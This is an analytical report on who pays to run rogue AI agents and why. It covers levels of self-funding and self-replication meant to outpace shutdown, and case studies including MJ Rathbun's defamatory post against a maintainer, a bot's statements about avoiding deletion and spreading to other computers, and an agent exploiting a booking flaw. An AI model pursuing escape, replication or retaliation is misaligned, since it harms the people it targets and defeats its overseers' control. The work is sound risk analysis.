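# Who would pay to run a rogue AI agent, and why

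## What it means to sponsor a rogue AI agent

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that keeps acting without effective human direction, either because it escaped from the people who ran it or because somebody deliberately released it. Running one costs money because it needs computing power, access to a language model and usually several paid online services, all of which a human operator normally supplies at present. A sponsor is a person or organization that knowingly pays an agent's running costs. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how investigators might detect AI systems outside human control, notes that little literature exists on what agents can do financially. If rogue agents cannot cover their own costs, how many exist and what they are used for depend heavily on who is willing to pay for them.

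### What an agent needs in order to run

A language model by itself only produces text in reply to text. It becomes an AI agent when a program runs it in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, such as opening a web page, running code or sending a message. The program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. An agent can work towards a goal this way for hours or days without a person prompting each step.

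Bollinger and colleagues describe an agent's machinery as a stack with hardware at the bottom. The model and the software that runs the agent's loop sit above it, and this software splits a goal into tasks and decides the order in which to use tools. A memory, usually a set of databases, carries information from one session to the next, and connections to outside services let the agent act on the world. The owner doesn't need to own much of this. When the model runs on a company's servers, a consumer laptop with an internet connection is enough, and the company charges for each call the agent makes. An agent that runs a downloadable model on its own machine avoids those charges, but somebody has to buy or rent a sufficiently powerful machine and pay for its electricity.

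A sponsor can also help an agent get accounts. Model providers, cloud hosts and social networks often ask customers to register with a payment card and sometimes to verify their identity. An agent has no legal identity of its own, so a person who lends it a name and a card provides something it could not easily buy.

An agent that earns nothing runs only as long as someone pays for it. Each step requires another call to the model, so the agent stops when the credit runs out and the calls fail. A cloud host will also shut down the server if no one pays the rent. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that model use for a very active agent costs around $75 a day, so a single modest payment buys a limited run. The program and its memory may remain on a disk, though, and anyone who has a copy and is willing to pay can start the agent again.

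A rogue agent could run without a sponsor by stealing computing. Bollinger and colleagues warn against assuming that an escaped agent would buy its computing legitimately, since it might break into other people's machines. The owners of those machines would be victims rather than sponsors, because they would be paying without knowing it.

### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels in how an agent might come to need no human payer.

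At Level 1, the agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and means of payment. The sponsor can easily shut it down by stopping the process or revoking the passwords.

Level 2 begins when the agent can hold and spend money without a person's help and its expected revenue over some period, such as a day or a week, at least equals its operating cost:

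$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The left side is expected revenue. The right side is the cost of model use (*inference*), external tools, rented servers and storage, cryptocurrency transaction fees, and failed attempts. Failed attempts can add a lot. If every attempt at a job costs the same and the agent succeeds one time in three, each success costs three times as much as a single attempt. An agent whose earnings meet the condition is self-funding, but it still depends on one host, and shutting down that host stops the agent no matter how much money it has.

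A Level 3 agent escapes this dependence by copying itself. It rents new servers, transfers its program, keys and memory to them, and resumes work there. Qu and colleagues argue that the line of copies persists when new copies start faster than others can shut them down. A Level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies, tools and code, so it can keep earning when platforms change their rules. At that point its builder can launch and detach, that is, start the agent and then give up the ability, or the intention, to steer or stop it. Qu and colleagues consider Level 4 a near-term possibility, though they accept that no fully self-sovereign agent existed when they wrote in April 2026.

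An agent's earnings can matter a good deal to a sponsor even when they fall well short of break-even, because the sponsor has to cover only the gap between what the agent costs and what it earns. An agent's recovery rate is the share of its costs that it earns back. A gift that would keep an agent with no income running for one month would keep an agent with a recovery rate of 80 per cent running for five, since only a fifth of each bill remains to be paid.

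A sponsor can also matter to an agent that covers its costs on average, because a bad week may still stop it if it has no reserve. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent could get by with profits from one narrow line of work, or with profits that come only now and then. An agent with occasional profits would need money to keep running between good periods, and a sponsor could provide it.

Sponsoring an agent becomes more expensive if it copies itself. Qu and colleagues place replication after self-funding, but an agent could have the technical skill to copy itself and still have no income. The sponsor would then have to cover each copy's bills, and a fixed budget divided among ten equally active copies would last a tenth as long.

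A sponsor pays to keep an agent running, whereas a customer pays it for work, such as writing a program. The customer's payment counts as earnings, even if the customer has never thought about whether the agent should exist. Donations count as sponsorship, so an agent that depends on them is not self-funding, even if they come from thousands of people and no single donor is essential.

### Which agents are rogue, and which payers are sponsors

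Other writers define "rogue" differently. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) applies the term to AI that has escaped human control and pursues its own goals, which leaves out an agent that someone released on purpose. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed AI agents inside the large developers in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report uses "rogue deployment" for agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. That definition suits the problem METR studied, but it excludes almost every sponsored agent, because a sponsor by definition knows about the agent.

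The definition should include deliberate release. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a single individual could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the links between cryptocurrency and AI, include both agents that people deploy to persist and agents that escape. The person who releases an agent is also likely to be the first to pay for running it.

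Three questions help to classify any particular case:

- Does the payer know what the agent does?
- Does the payer want it to do that?
- Can the payer stop it?

A fraudster might rent a server for an agent that writes phishing messages. He reads its logs, changes its instructions when fewer people reply, and can switch it off at any time. The agent may do great harm, but it is not rogue, because he directs it. Bollinger and colleagues call this malicious use and exclude it from their study of loss of control because they see the threat as the human, who uses the AI as a tool.

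A hobbyist might set up an agent to post on social media, then lose interest and leave a payment card on file. She no longer knows what the agent does and has no particular wish for it to continue. The agent is rogue because nobody is directing it, but it is fragile because she could end it by cancelling the card. She is its sponsor if she notices the charge every month and lets it go through, but not if she has forgotten the subscription.

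Suppose an agent has escaped from a company, and a stranger who sympathises with it sends it money. He wants it to carry on and knows roughly what it does, although he may have learned much of this from the agent's own messages. He can stop sending money, but he cannot switch the agent off, recover what he has already sent, or prevent someone else from taking his place. He is a patron, which means a sponsor who gives money to an agent that someone else built and does not direct it. People may also become patrons of an AI persona, a stable character that an AI system presents and that its followers come to care about.

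The power to shut down an agent is separate from the power to stop funding it. A payer who controls the server can end the agent, but one who only sends money can end only his own contribution. A patron who hosts the agent at home can do both, and the agent may still be rogue if he leaves all its decisions to it. An agent is rogue when nobody effectively directs it, and a person can be able to shut it down without ever directing it.

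The answers can also change while the agent runs. If the fraudster has paid his server bill three months in advance and the police arrest him, the tool he controlled may become a rogue agent until the prepaid time runs out.

These distinctions may also matter in law. Qu and colleagues suggest that people who materially enable or benefit from such an agent should keep some legal liability, especially where required safeguards are missing. Allen and colleagues observe that the prosecution of the developers of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, depended more on their continuing work to run the service than on their writing its code. They add that it is unclear who could be prosecuted on that basis if no human directs an agent's transactions. A sponsor who pays the bills every month looks like a more natural target than a builder who is no longer involved, although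 no rule that Allen and colleagues cite settles the question.

### Why a crypto wallet does not make an agent independent

A crypto wallet is an account on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Whoever holds the wallet's secret key, whether a person or a piece of software, controls the money in it, and no bank has to approve the holder. On this basis, *The Agent Economy* (2026) envisions agents as economic peers of humans, with their own wallets and with identities independent of any human operator. Qu and colleagues, who warn about such agents, also consider wallets a necessary component, because nobody can disable a wallet on the blockchain itself.

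Allen and colleagues list the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous among the field's misconceptions. They think it confuses two meanings of "autonomous". In AI research, an autonomous system acts on what it perceives and learns rather than only following fixed rules. In writing about blockchains, an autonomous program is one that outsiders cannot easily tamper with, censor or shut down. Modern agents already have a good deal of autonomy in the first sense, and a wallet does not add to it. It also does not protect an agent from shutdown, since an administrator can still turn off the server and a model provider can still refuse the agent's requests. A wallet does automate transactions, so the agent can trade and pay without a person approving each one, but conventional payment systems can provide that too.

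The money is less secure than the blockchain. Many payment schemes for agents rely on stablecoins, tokens that track the US dollar. Allen and colleagues note that the companies behind the two best-known stablecoins can freeze them and do so in response to sanctions. The developer may also still have access to the funds. In one arrangement that Qu and colleagues describe, an agent and its copies share a wallet with the developer, who can hinder them by withdrawing the balance. In another, each copy has a private wallet and passes part of its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. The developer gives up both the money and the control only when every copy has its own wallet and passes nothing on. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first.

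A wallet gives an agent a way to pay its bills, but the wallet may be empty. Anyone who knows its address can send money to it without meeting the builder or dealing with the host. That makes it much easier for strangers to become patrons, though it gives them no control over the agent.

### Who the sponsors might be

The sponsor pool is all the people and organizations willing to sponsor a rogue AI agent at a given time, together with their budgets. Its plausible members fall into seven classes, each with a commonly attributed motive.

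| Possible sponsor | Motive usually supposed |
|---|---|
| Pranksters | Amusement, or curiosity about what will happen |
| Patrons of AI personas | Attachment to a character, or interest in it as art |
| Token speculators | Profit from a cryptocurrency associated with the agent |
| Builders of independent agents | Experiment, profit or principle |
| People who want AI freed or in charge | Belief that AI deserves freedom or would govern better |
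| Criminals | Income from fraud, theft or extortion |
| States | Espionage, sabotage or influence that they can deny |

The classes overlap, and one person may move between them, for instance by launching an agent as a joke and later profiting from a token that its followers trade. Speculators fit the definition of a sponsor least well. They buy a token because they hope its price will rise, and many may never think about the server bill. Their money helps the agent only if the agent or its keeper holds some of the tokens or receives a share of the trading fees.

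Criminals and states may have larger budgets than a prankster or a fan. But a buyer who wants a reliable tool has good reason to keep the power to direct and stop it, and an agent under that control is not rogue. Their budgets therefore count as potential sponsorship only to the extent that they would pay for an agent they do not control.

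## Case reports: pranks and experiments, from ChaosGPT to MJ Rathbun

Two agents that private individuals set up and paid for have become widely known. One was ChaosGPT, whose owner instructed it in April 2023 to destroy humanity. The other was MJ Rathbun, which published an attack on a volunteer programmer in February 2026. Both owners stayed anonymous, and both seem to have acted more out of curiosity than for money or out of conviction. The agents' actions are fairly well documented, but the owners' reasons are much harder to establish.

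### ChaosGPT

On 5 April 2023, an anonymous person posted a YouTube video of ChaosGPT at work. The agent was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model write its own next instruction. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* identifies the model as GPT-3.5, a commercial model that the owner used through OpenAI's official interface. The agent could browse the web, read and save files, run code and exchange messages with other agents.

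Auto-GPT's makers designed it to develop business ideas. Its user gives it a name, a character and some goals, and ChaosGPT's owner made the character a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) gives the five goals:

1. Destroy humanity, as a threat to the AI and to the planet.
2. Establish global dominance by accumulating power and resources.
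3. Cause chaos and destruction, for amusement or experiment.
4. Control humanity by manipulating people's emotions, through social media and other channels.
5. Attain immortality through continued existence, replication and evolution.

The owner also switched on "continuous mode", in which the program runs each step without waiting for approval. The video showed the program's warning that this mode could make it run forever or do things its user would not normally authorise.

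The agent began by searching Google for the most destructive weapon ever built and found the Tsar Bomba, which the Soviet Union exploded in 1961. It then wrote that it would need more power before it could get such a weapon, and that the best way to gain power was to manipulate people within the law. Next, it posted on Twitter that humans were selfish and needed to be eliminated. Neither The Decoder nor Inquirer Technology describes any attempt by the agent to earn money or copy itself, although its fifth goal called for replication.

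Twitter suspended the account on 20 April, and the public updates ended. The suspension removed the agent's main outlet but could not have stopped the program, so the owner either stopped running it or continued in private.

Neither press account reports how much the owner spent. Inquirer Technology reported that the video had over 105,000 views by 12 April, a week after it appeared. It also writes that the owner had wondered whether ChatGPT could destroy humanity, but it cites no interview or statement, so this may be the newspaper's guess.

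We therefore have to infer the motive from what the owner did. They gave the agent the goals of a cartoon villain, filmed the setup, left the safety warning in the film and connected the agent to a public account. This suggests that they wanted an audience, since somebody seriously planning mass murder would have good reason not to do all of this. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because someone who is joking may also sincerely want the destruction, and some people do express destructive wishes in surveys.

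ChaosGPT barely counts as a rogue agent. Its owner chose the goals and could presumably have ended the run at any time, but in continuous mode the model chose each step. The prank shows that a person may pay for an agent with a harmful goal without caring much whether it succeeds.

### MJ Rathbun

By early 2026 it had become easier to leave an agent running for days. OpenClaw, an open-source program first released in November 2025, runs on the owner's machine and wakes the agent at set intervals. It stores the agent's personality in a plain text file called SOUL.md that both the owner and the agent can edit.

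Somebody used OpenClaw to create MJ Rathbun and gave it an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Around 10 February 2026, the agent submitted a small change that was supposed to make matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, slightly faster. Scott Shambaugh, an engineer and volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, turned it down.

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's series of blog posts about the affair, gives two reasons for rejecting the agent's code. To spare its volunteers work, the project required a human to take part in new contributions. Shambaugh had also written up the task as an exercise for beginners, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later concluded that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the code from anyone.

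The agent responded with a link to an 1,100-word post on its own blog that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and gatekeeping. The agent had researched him, and the post contained factual errors of the kind language models often produce. It later posted an apology on the same blog, but the attack stayed online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where people had followed a link to its blog rather than to his account or the original discussion.

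Shambaugh asked readers for help working out how the agent operated, and one showed him how to extract its activity from GitHub. He found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. The agent then kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about it.

The operator came forward six days after the attack but remained anonymous. In a statement reproduced by Shambaugh, they describe the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. They had installed it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected their personal data. They also rotated between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

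The operator supervised the agent very little. It scheduled its own reminders to look for projects, fix bugs and answer comments, and it kept the blog so that the operator could read about its work instead of receiving messages. The operator mostly sent it replies of five to ten words, and when it reported a comment from a maintainer, they usually told it to respond without asking them first. The operator says they didn't order the attack or read it before publication, and that their only reaction to the complaints was to tell the agent to act more professionally.

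The operator's statement, as bb88 reposted it in *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun*, covers "the last two weeks or so". The operator therefore left the agent running for six days of a fairly short run after learning, at some point, that it had attacked somebody, and did not explain why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes an apology that applied only "if" the experiment had harmed Shambaugh. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

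If the statement is accurate, MJ Rathbun was a rogue agent whose sponsor could have stopped it at any time. The operator could still steer it after launching it, but rarely did.

### Whether the operator ordered the attack

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. He did not calculate these figures, but he sets out the evidence for each possibility.

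His case for autonomy rests largely on the agent's speed and writing style. The agent researched him and published posts of about 1,000 words in succession, faster than a person could have by hand. The posts had common marks of AI writing, whereas the operator's statement rambled and had spelling mistakes. The apostrophes also differed, which suggests that the operator wrote the statement in a word processor and pasted it in. The agent's apology and the absence of further attacks do not fit a troll, and there was little reason to expect the story to spread. The attack stayed online after the apology, which suggests that nobody was monitoring the blog.

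An autonomous attack could still have had a human cause. The agent's SOUL.md file included the line "Your a scientific programming God" and instructions not to stand down and to champion free speech. The mistakes in that line and in "1st ammendment" suggest that a person typed them. Other lines look like AI writing, and OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it. The operator said they did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared or changed. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote some provocative lines and the agent added others.

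The operator may have directed the attack. Shambaugh points out that nobody can verify the operator's account. There are no logs beyond GitHub, the published SOUL.md may be made up, and the operator could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours. The operator might have wanted attention or enjoyed trolling, and waiting six days does not look like remorse. Somebody also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story taking off on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. An operator could have profited from it, though Shambaugh suspects that opportunistic outsiders created it.

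He leaves some chance that a person wrote everything, because no agent was known to have made such an attack before and a study of the social network Moltbook seemed to show that humans often pose as agents.

The activity log is strong evidence against a human impostor, since few people could keep up regular work for 59 hours. It is much weaker evidence of who initiated the attack. Shambaugh said in an interview with Weiss (2026), *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that the attack took only one or two of those hours and that somebody could have been steering the agent for part of the time. An agent that worked alone for 57 hours and followed an angry instruction for the other two would have left much the same log. Shambaugh still told Weiss that the operator's account of being hands-off was "more probable than not".

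Other observers were more cautious. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a note on Shambaugh's first post, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that an OpenClaw agent might well publish such an attack unprompted, but that an owner could easily prompt one to do it while staying in full control. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent". According to *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI systems, neither the operator nor observers could determine why the agent wrote the attack.

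Shambaugh argues that whether the operator ordered the attack makes little difference to victims, because cheap and untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. But it does affect what the operator was paying for. MJ Rathbun was either a tool that did its best-known harm under human direction, or an agent that did that harm while its owner funded and neglected it.

### How much of Moltbook was human

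Moltbook is a discussion forum that opened in late January 2026 and was meant only for AI agents, many of them running on OpenClaw. Within days people were sharing screenshots in which agents appeared to claim consciousness, start a religion and call for the end of humanity. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University study, *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), as estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity, but the study measured something narrower.

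Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over fourteen days and looked at the gaps between each account's posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, and on Moltbook the minimum interval was four hours. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, while an owner who tells it to post whenever they feel like it will break the rhythm. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean:

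$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Suppose an agent posts after gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours. The mean gap is 4 hours, and the coefficient of variation (CoV) is about 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but a CoV above 1. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

| Timing of posts | Li's interpretation | Share of classified accounts |
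|---|---|---|
| CoV below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| CoV from 0.5 to 1.0 | Ambiguous | 29.9% |
| CoV above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The 54.8 per cent is thus a share of accounts, not of activity. It includes any account whose irregular timing suggests human prompting, even if the agent wrote every word after its owner told it to post. Li could classify only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, so it is unknown how the other 82 per cent would divide. The accounts classed as human-influenced make up just under 10 per cent of all accounts in the data, and those classed as autonomous less than 3 per cent.

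Li also could not test the method directly, because there was no sample of accounts whose human involvement was already known. Technical faults can make an unattended agent's timing irregular, and an owner can make an agent look regular by scheduling prompts. Li found no significant association between the timing classes and promotional language or other signs of human involvement.

To confirm the method, Li relied mainly on a security breach that took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, after which every agent needed new login credentials. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this to mean that people who influenced their agents' posts came back first. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2 per cent before the shutdown to 47.9 per cent in the days after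 it, and explains this by saying that scheduled agents resumed before their human operators returned. The two explanations conflict, so the shutdown supports the method less firmly than Li claims.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (March 2026) acknowledges that humans may imitate agents and that one person may control several, but gives no estimate. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (April 2026), researchers counted 6,384 posts from one account in 15 days. They considered the posting volumes consistent with substantial automation but did not check whether the accounts were non-human.

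Li's other findings are more informative about sponsors than the headline figure is. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts stood behind Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of roughly 88 each. Registering an agent took little effort, so most of them may never have run for long, but the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of people behind them.

Many owners also lost interest quickly. Of the 629 accounts that Li first classed as autonomous, 474 (about 75 per cent) posted nothing in the following days. Li suggests that many were experiments that their owners abandoned. Some owners may have abandoned theirs by not bothering to renew the credentials.

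Some evidence also points to a wish for attention. Li traced six viral themes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. Threads started by human-influenced accounts drew 24 comments on average, against 15 for those started by autonomous accounts. Calls for the end of humanity, which resembled ChaosGPT's tweets, fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of posts after the shutdown. Li concludes that people had been keeping such content going, though interest in the joke may also have faded.

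### The two sponsors compared

Neither owner published a bill. In a GitHub comment, MJ Rathbun wrote that its operator had told it not to "waste tokens arguing" with maintainers. Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text, so the operator may have been concerned about cost. Shambaugh warns against relying on the comment, which is confused and also claims that the agent deployed itself.

Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent costs $75 a day. At that rate, MJ Rathbun would have cost around $185 for the 59 hours, $450 for the six days after the attack and $1,050 for two weeks. The real sum could have been much smaller, since the operator may have used cheap models. Many hobbyists could afford even the highest of these figures for a short time, but few would want to pay it every month for years.

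Both agents were active in public for about two weeks. The similarity may be a coincidence, but nothing in either case suggests that the sponsor meant to run the agent for years.

The owners differed more in what they wanted from the public. ChaosGPT was a show with a video channel and a Twitter account, and it would have had little point without viewers. MJ Rathbun's operator said the blog was for their own convenience, and the agent drew a large audience only after the attack. Shambaugh believes the operator then became too interested in the outcome to shut the agent down. If he is right, public attention kept the agent running after it had become harmful, though it was not the reason for the launch.

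ChaosGPT's updates ended when it lost its Twitter account, and MJ Rathbun's activity ended after publicity and a direct request from the person it had attacked. There is no sign that money ran out in either case. Boredom, embarrassment or the loss of an audience may stop sponsors like these sooner than cost does. As far as anyone knows, both sponsors paid the costs themselves, unlike the creator of Truth Terminal, an AI persona that attracted money from strangers.

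### Similar cases

Willison compares MJ Rathbun with AI Village, a project whose agents sent unsolicited "acts of kindness" to prominent open-source programmers in December 2025. The recipients considered the messages a waste of time, but the agents did not attack anyone to get their way. The people behind AI Village were also identifiable, so recipients could complain to them.

In August 2026, Willison (2026) recorded a case in which an OpenClaw agent found that an Australian gym's booking site did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tested the flaw by removing the stranger at the top of a waiting list, which moved its user from fourth place to third. It overstepped, but it was doing a specific errand for a user it answered to and had not been left running through neglect.

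*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), a paper on how open-source projects govern AI contributions, links four incidents from 2025 and 2026 to gaps in project rules. Two involve MJ Rathbun, which also submitted code to SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The other two are streams of nuisance contributions to SymPy and to LLVM, a set of tools for building programming languages. The paper covers only harm through code contributions, so it cannot show how often neglected agents cause trouble elsewhere.

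### What anonymous owners can tell us

The operator posted the statement on the agent's own blog, so whoever wrote it had access to the agent's accounts. The GitHub log independently confirms that the agent worked for long periods without constant steering. Together, these facts make it very likely that a real person set up a real agent and left it largely alone.

The statement is much weaker evidence of what the operator intended. The SOUL.md in the statement matches the one the agent published, which Shambaugh counts in the operator's favour. But the operator could post to the same blog, so the two copies are not independent evidence. The private messages between operator and agent, the edit history of SOUL.md and the bills from the model providers would be better evidence. The operator has not released the messages or bills, and because the operator rotated between providers, none of them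 would hold a complete record.

MJ Rathbun's operator also had a reason to play down their role, since people forgive neglect more easily than ordering an attack. ChaosGPT's owner stood to gain by exaggerating the agent's danger, because a more alarming agent was more entertaining. Neither risked much by misleading people. Shambaugh told Weiss that identifying MJ Rathbun's operator would take a subpoena to GitHub, then another to Google, and that even those might not be enough.

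The known cases are also an unusual sample. ChaosGPT became famous because its owner advertised it, and MJ Rathbun because it picked a target who understood the technology and had time to investigate. Someone who quietly pays for an agent that annoys nobody has no reason to issue a statement, and a victim who can't tell that an agent is involved may blame a human stranger. The two cases show that curiosity can be enough to make someone a sponsor, but they can't be used to estimate how many such people there are.

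## Case report: Truth Terminal, its patron and its token buyers

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts on X. Its builder, Andy Ayrey, is an independent developer in New Zealand who treats the bot partly as art and partly as research on how language models behave. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, and over the following months cryptocurrency traders sent it tokens with a market value of millions of dollars. Unlike ChaosGPT and MJ Rathbun, Truth Terminal drew money from people who neither built nor ran it. Andreessen gave because he liked the bot, while most of the traders wanted the price of a coin to rise.

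### How Ayrey built the bot

In early 2024, Ayrey began having long conversations with Claude Opus, an AI model made by Anthropic, and gradually coaxed it away from its usual cautious manner. He then set up two copies of the model to talk to each other without him and published the results on a website, Infinite Backrooms. There were 9,000 of these conversations, according to a profile of Ayrey in the online magazine Pirate Wires. In one of them, the two copies made up a religion about "goatse", an obscene picture that people on the early internet shared to shock each other.

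Ayrey next tried to make a model that talked like him. He started with Llama 70B, which Meta lets anyone download, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a small collection of text from his own conversations with Claude. A mistake in his code gave too much weight to the moments when he had said something that made Claude refuse, and the resulting model was crude, attention-seeking and preoccupied with goatse.

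The model also wrote that it didn't want to be deleted and that it wanted to get onto other computers. These statements are weak evidence of any lasting goal, though they match what people fear a rogue agent might want. Ayrey had talked to Claude at length about consciousness and self-awareness, and a model that learned from those conversations would be likely to write this way.

Ayrey gave the model an account on X in the summer of 2024, and it gained 8,000 followers in its first week.

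### What Ayrey controlled

Much of the early coverage treated Truth Terminal as independent. *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* (Squiffs) described the account as "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence", although it also mentions that the bot had human operators.

Ayrey described a more hands-on process in an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. A language model can continue the same text in many ways. Ayrey would have the model generate several of these "branches" and continue from the ones he found most novel, so he chose which lines of thought it developed.

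He also decided what the public saw. *Permissionless Funding* (International Business Times, July 2024) reports that he checked posts for "isms and infohazards", meaning prejudice and information that could do harm, before they went out. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) adds that he removed racism but allowed sexual content, and chose which posts the bot replied to.

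This gave Ayrey a veto, but other people still influenced what the bot wrote. When traders flooded it with messages about their coins, Ayrey complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling". His veto was not much help when every draft advertised coins. He eventually built a filter that reduced the bot's exposure to messages about cryptocurrency.

Truth Terminal could not spend its money without a human's agreement. Lazar points out that it was useless to trick the bot into promising a transfer, because it could act only through Ayrey. All Global News' *Truth Terminal* describes a stricter arrangement, in which Ayrey had no direct access to the money and every withdrawal needed approval from both him and a group called the Truth Terminal council. The two accounts disagree about whether Ayrey could spend the money by himself.

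Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024), a sceptical report, notes that Ayrey could also have shut the bot down at any time. Truth Terminal was therefore not a rogue agent. Its case is still evidence of what makes strangers give money to an AI persona, though some may have given only because a known and apparently responsible person was looking after the bot.

### Andreessen's grant

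Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was among the first few dozen people to follow Truth Terminal. He soon began negotiating with it in public.

The bot announced that they were discussing "buying me and releasing me". According to International Business Times, its posts then rejected a sale and proposed that Andreessen should take on an obligation to release it, or something equally good, as open source. Andreessen suggested a grant instead of an investment and asked what it needed. The bot listed:

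- a processor of its own
- $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings"
- $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security"

The last sum was a reserve in case the bot was "locked up" or could no longer make money. The bot also described a plan to launch a token that only people who had interacted with it enough could buy. Andreessen called the terms "acceptable" and sent about $50,000 in bitcoin on 9 July. The two sums on the list total $30,000 to $45,000, so the grant left at least $5,000 for the processor.

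Andreessen explained himself that October on the podcast he hosts with his business partner, Ben Horowitz. ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024) provides a transcript that was translated into Chinese and back, so it is a reasonable guide to what he meant but not to his exact words. He said he had found the bot very funny. He had thought of offering it investment terms but decided a random bot was not worth investing in, so he gave it an unconditional research grant. His firm was already making small grants to independent developers who experimented with language models. He acknowledged that giving the bot money amounted to giving Ayrey money.

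At first, Andreessen wondered whether Ayrey was writing the jokes himself. Ayrey sent him the bot's conversation logs, which convinced him that the model did write that way. Andreessen recalled exchanging private messages with Ayrey for several months, but the account was only a few weeks old when Andreessen made the grant, so most of those messages must have come later.

Some of the attention came from supporters of effective accelerationism, the view that AI progress should be sped up, not restrained, which is unrelated to the violent extremism also called accelerationism. Protos lists these supporters among the account's early followers and among the people whose hopes the story confirmed. Their interest makes it easy to assume that Andreessen paid to speed up AI or to help one break free.

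Andreessen's own account gives this reading only limited support. He and Horowitz complained on the podcast about overcautious chatbots, and he spoke warmly of the hackers who were trying to make models less restrained. He clearly sympathised with this kind of project, but he did not say that he gave the money to accelerate AI or to free the bot. He offered a grant, although the bot's posts had asked for an obligation to release it.

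By the time of the podcast, a coin that the bot promoted was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and Andreessen wanted to make clear that neither he nor his firm had any connection with the coin. This gave him a reason to present the payment as a gift. But he had already called it a grant in July, three months before the coin existed, which makes his explanation more believable.

Protos suggests that Andreessen and Ayrey both played up the bot's independence for an audience. This fits Andreessen's stated motives, since negotiating in public with a rude bot is funny as well as a way to fund research. Someone can give money for these reasons without believing that the AI has feelings or rights.

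Ayrey was already running Truth Terminal without the $50,000 grant, so the grant did not keep it going. At Bollinger and colleagues' figure of $75 a day, the money would cover almost two years of operation. The only spending Andreessen described was $1,000 paid to Ayrey for a tool that let the bot make images.

Andreessen also said the bot wrote as though it owned a bitcoin wallet before it had one, and that Ayrey then created one for it. Ayrey told Agnew that the model's humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf. Ayrey might have wanted an excuse to do these things, but the bot's text seems to have influenced how he equipped it.

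### How the bot acquired a fortune

A memecoin is a cryptocurrency with no use beyond speculation, usually based on a joke. Websites such as Pump.fun let anyone create one in a few clicks. Lazar describes swarms of automated accounts on X that look for popular jokes and promote coins named after them.

In October 2024, Truth Terminal was posting about "Goatseus Maximus", a species of goatse it had invented. Someone created a memecoin with that name, known as GOAT, on the Solana blockchain. A user on X asked the bot for a wallet address so people could send it some of the coins, and it replied with one. Traders who had bought GOAT then coaxed the bot into talking about the coin until it posted, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana."

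Nobody has established who created the coin. Ayrey said neither he nor the bot created it. Lazar notes that Ayrey had signalled in August that he might do something similar, though this is not evidence that he did. Ayrey had a financial interest in the coin's success, since he reported owning 1.25 million GOAT, worth over $800,000 in late October.

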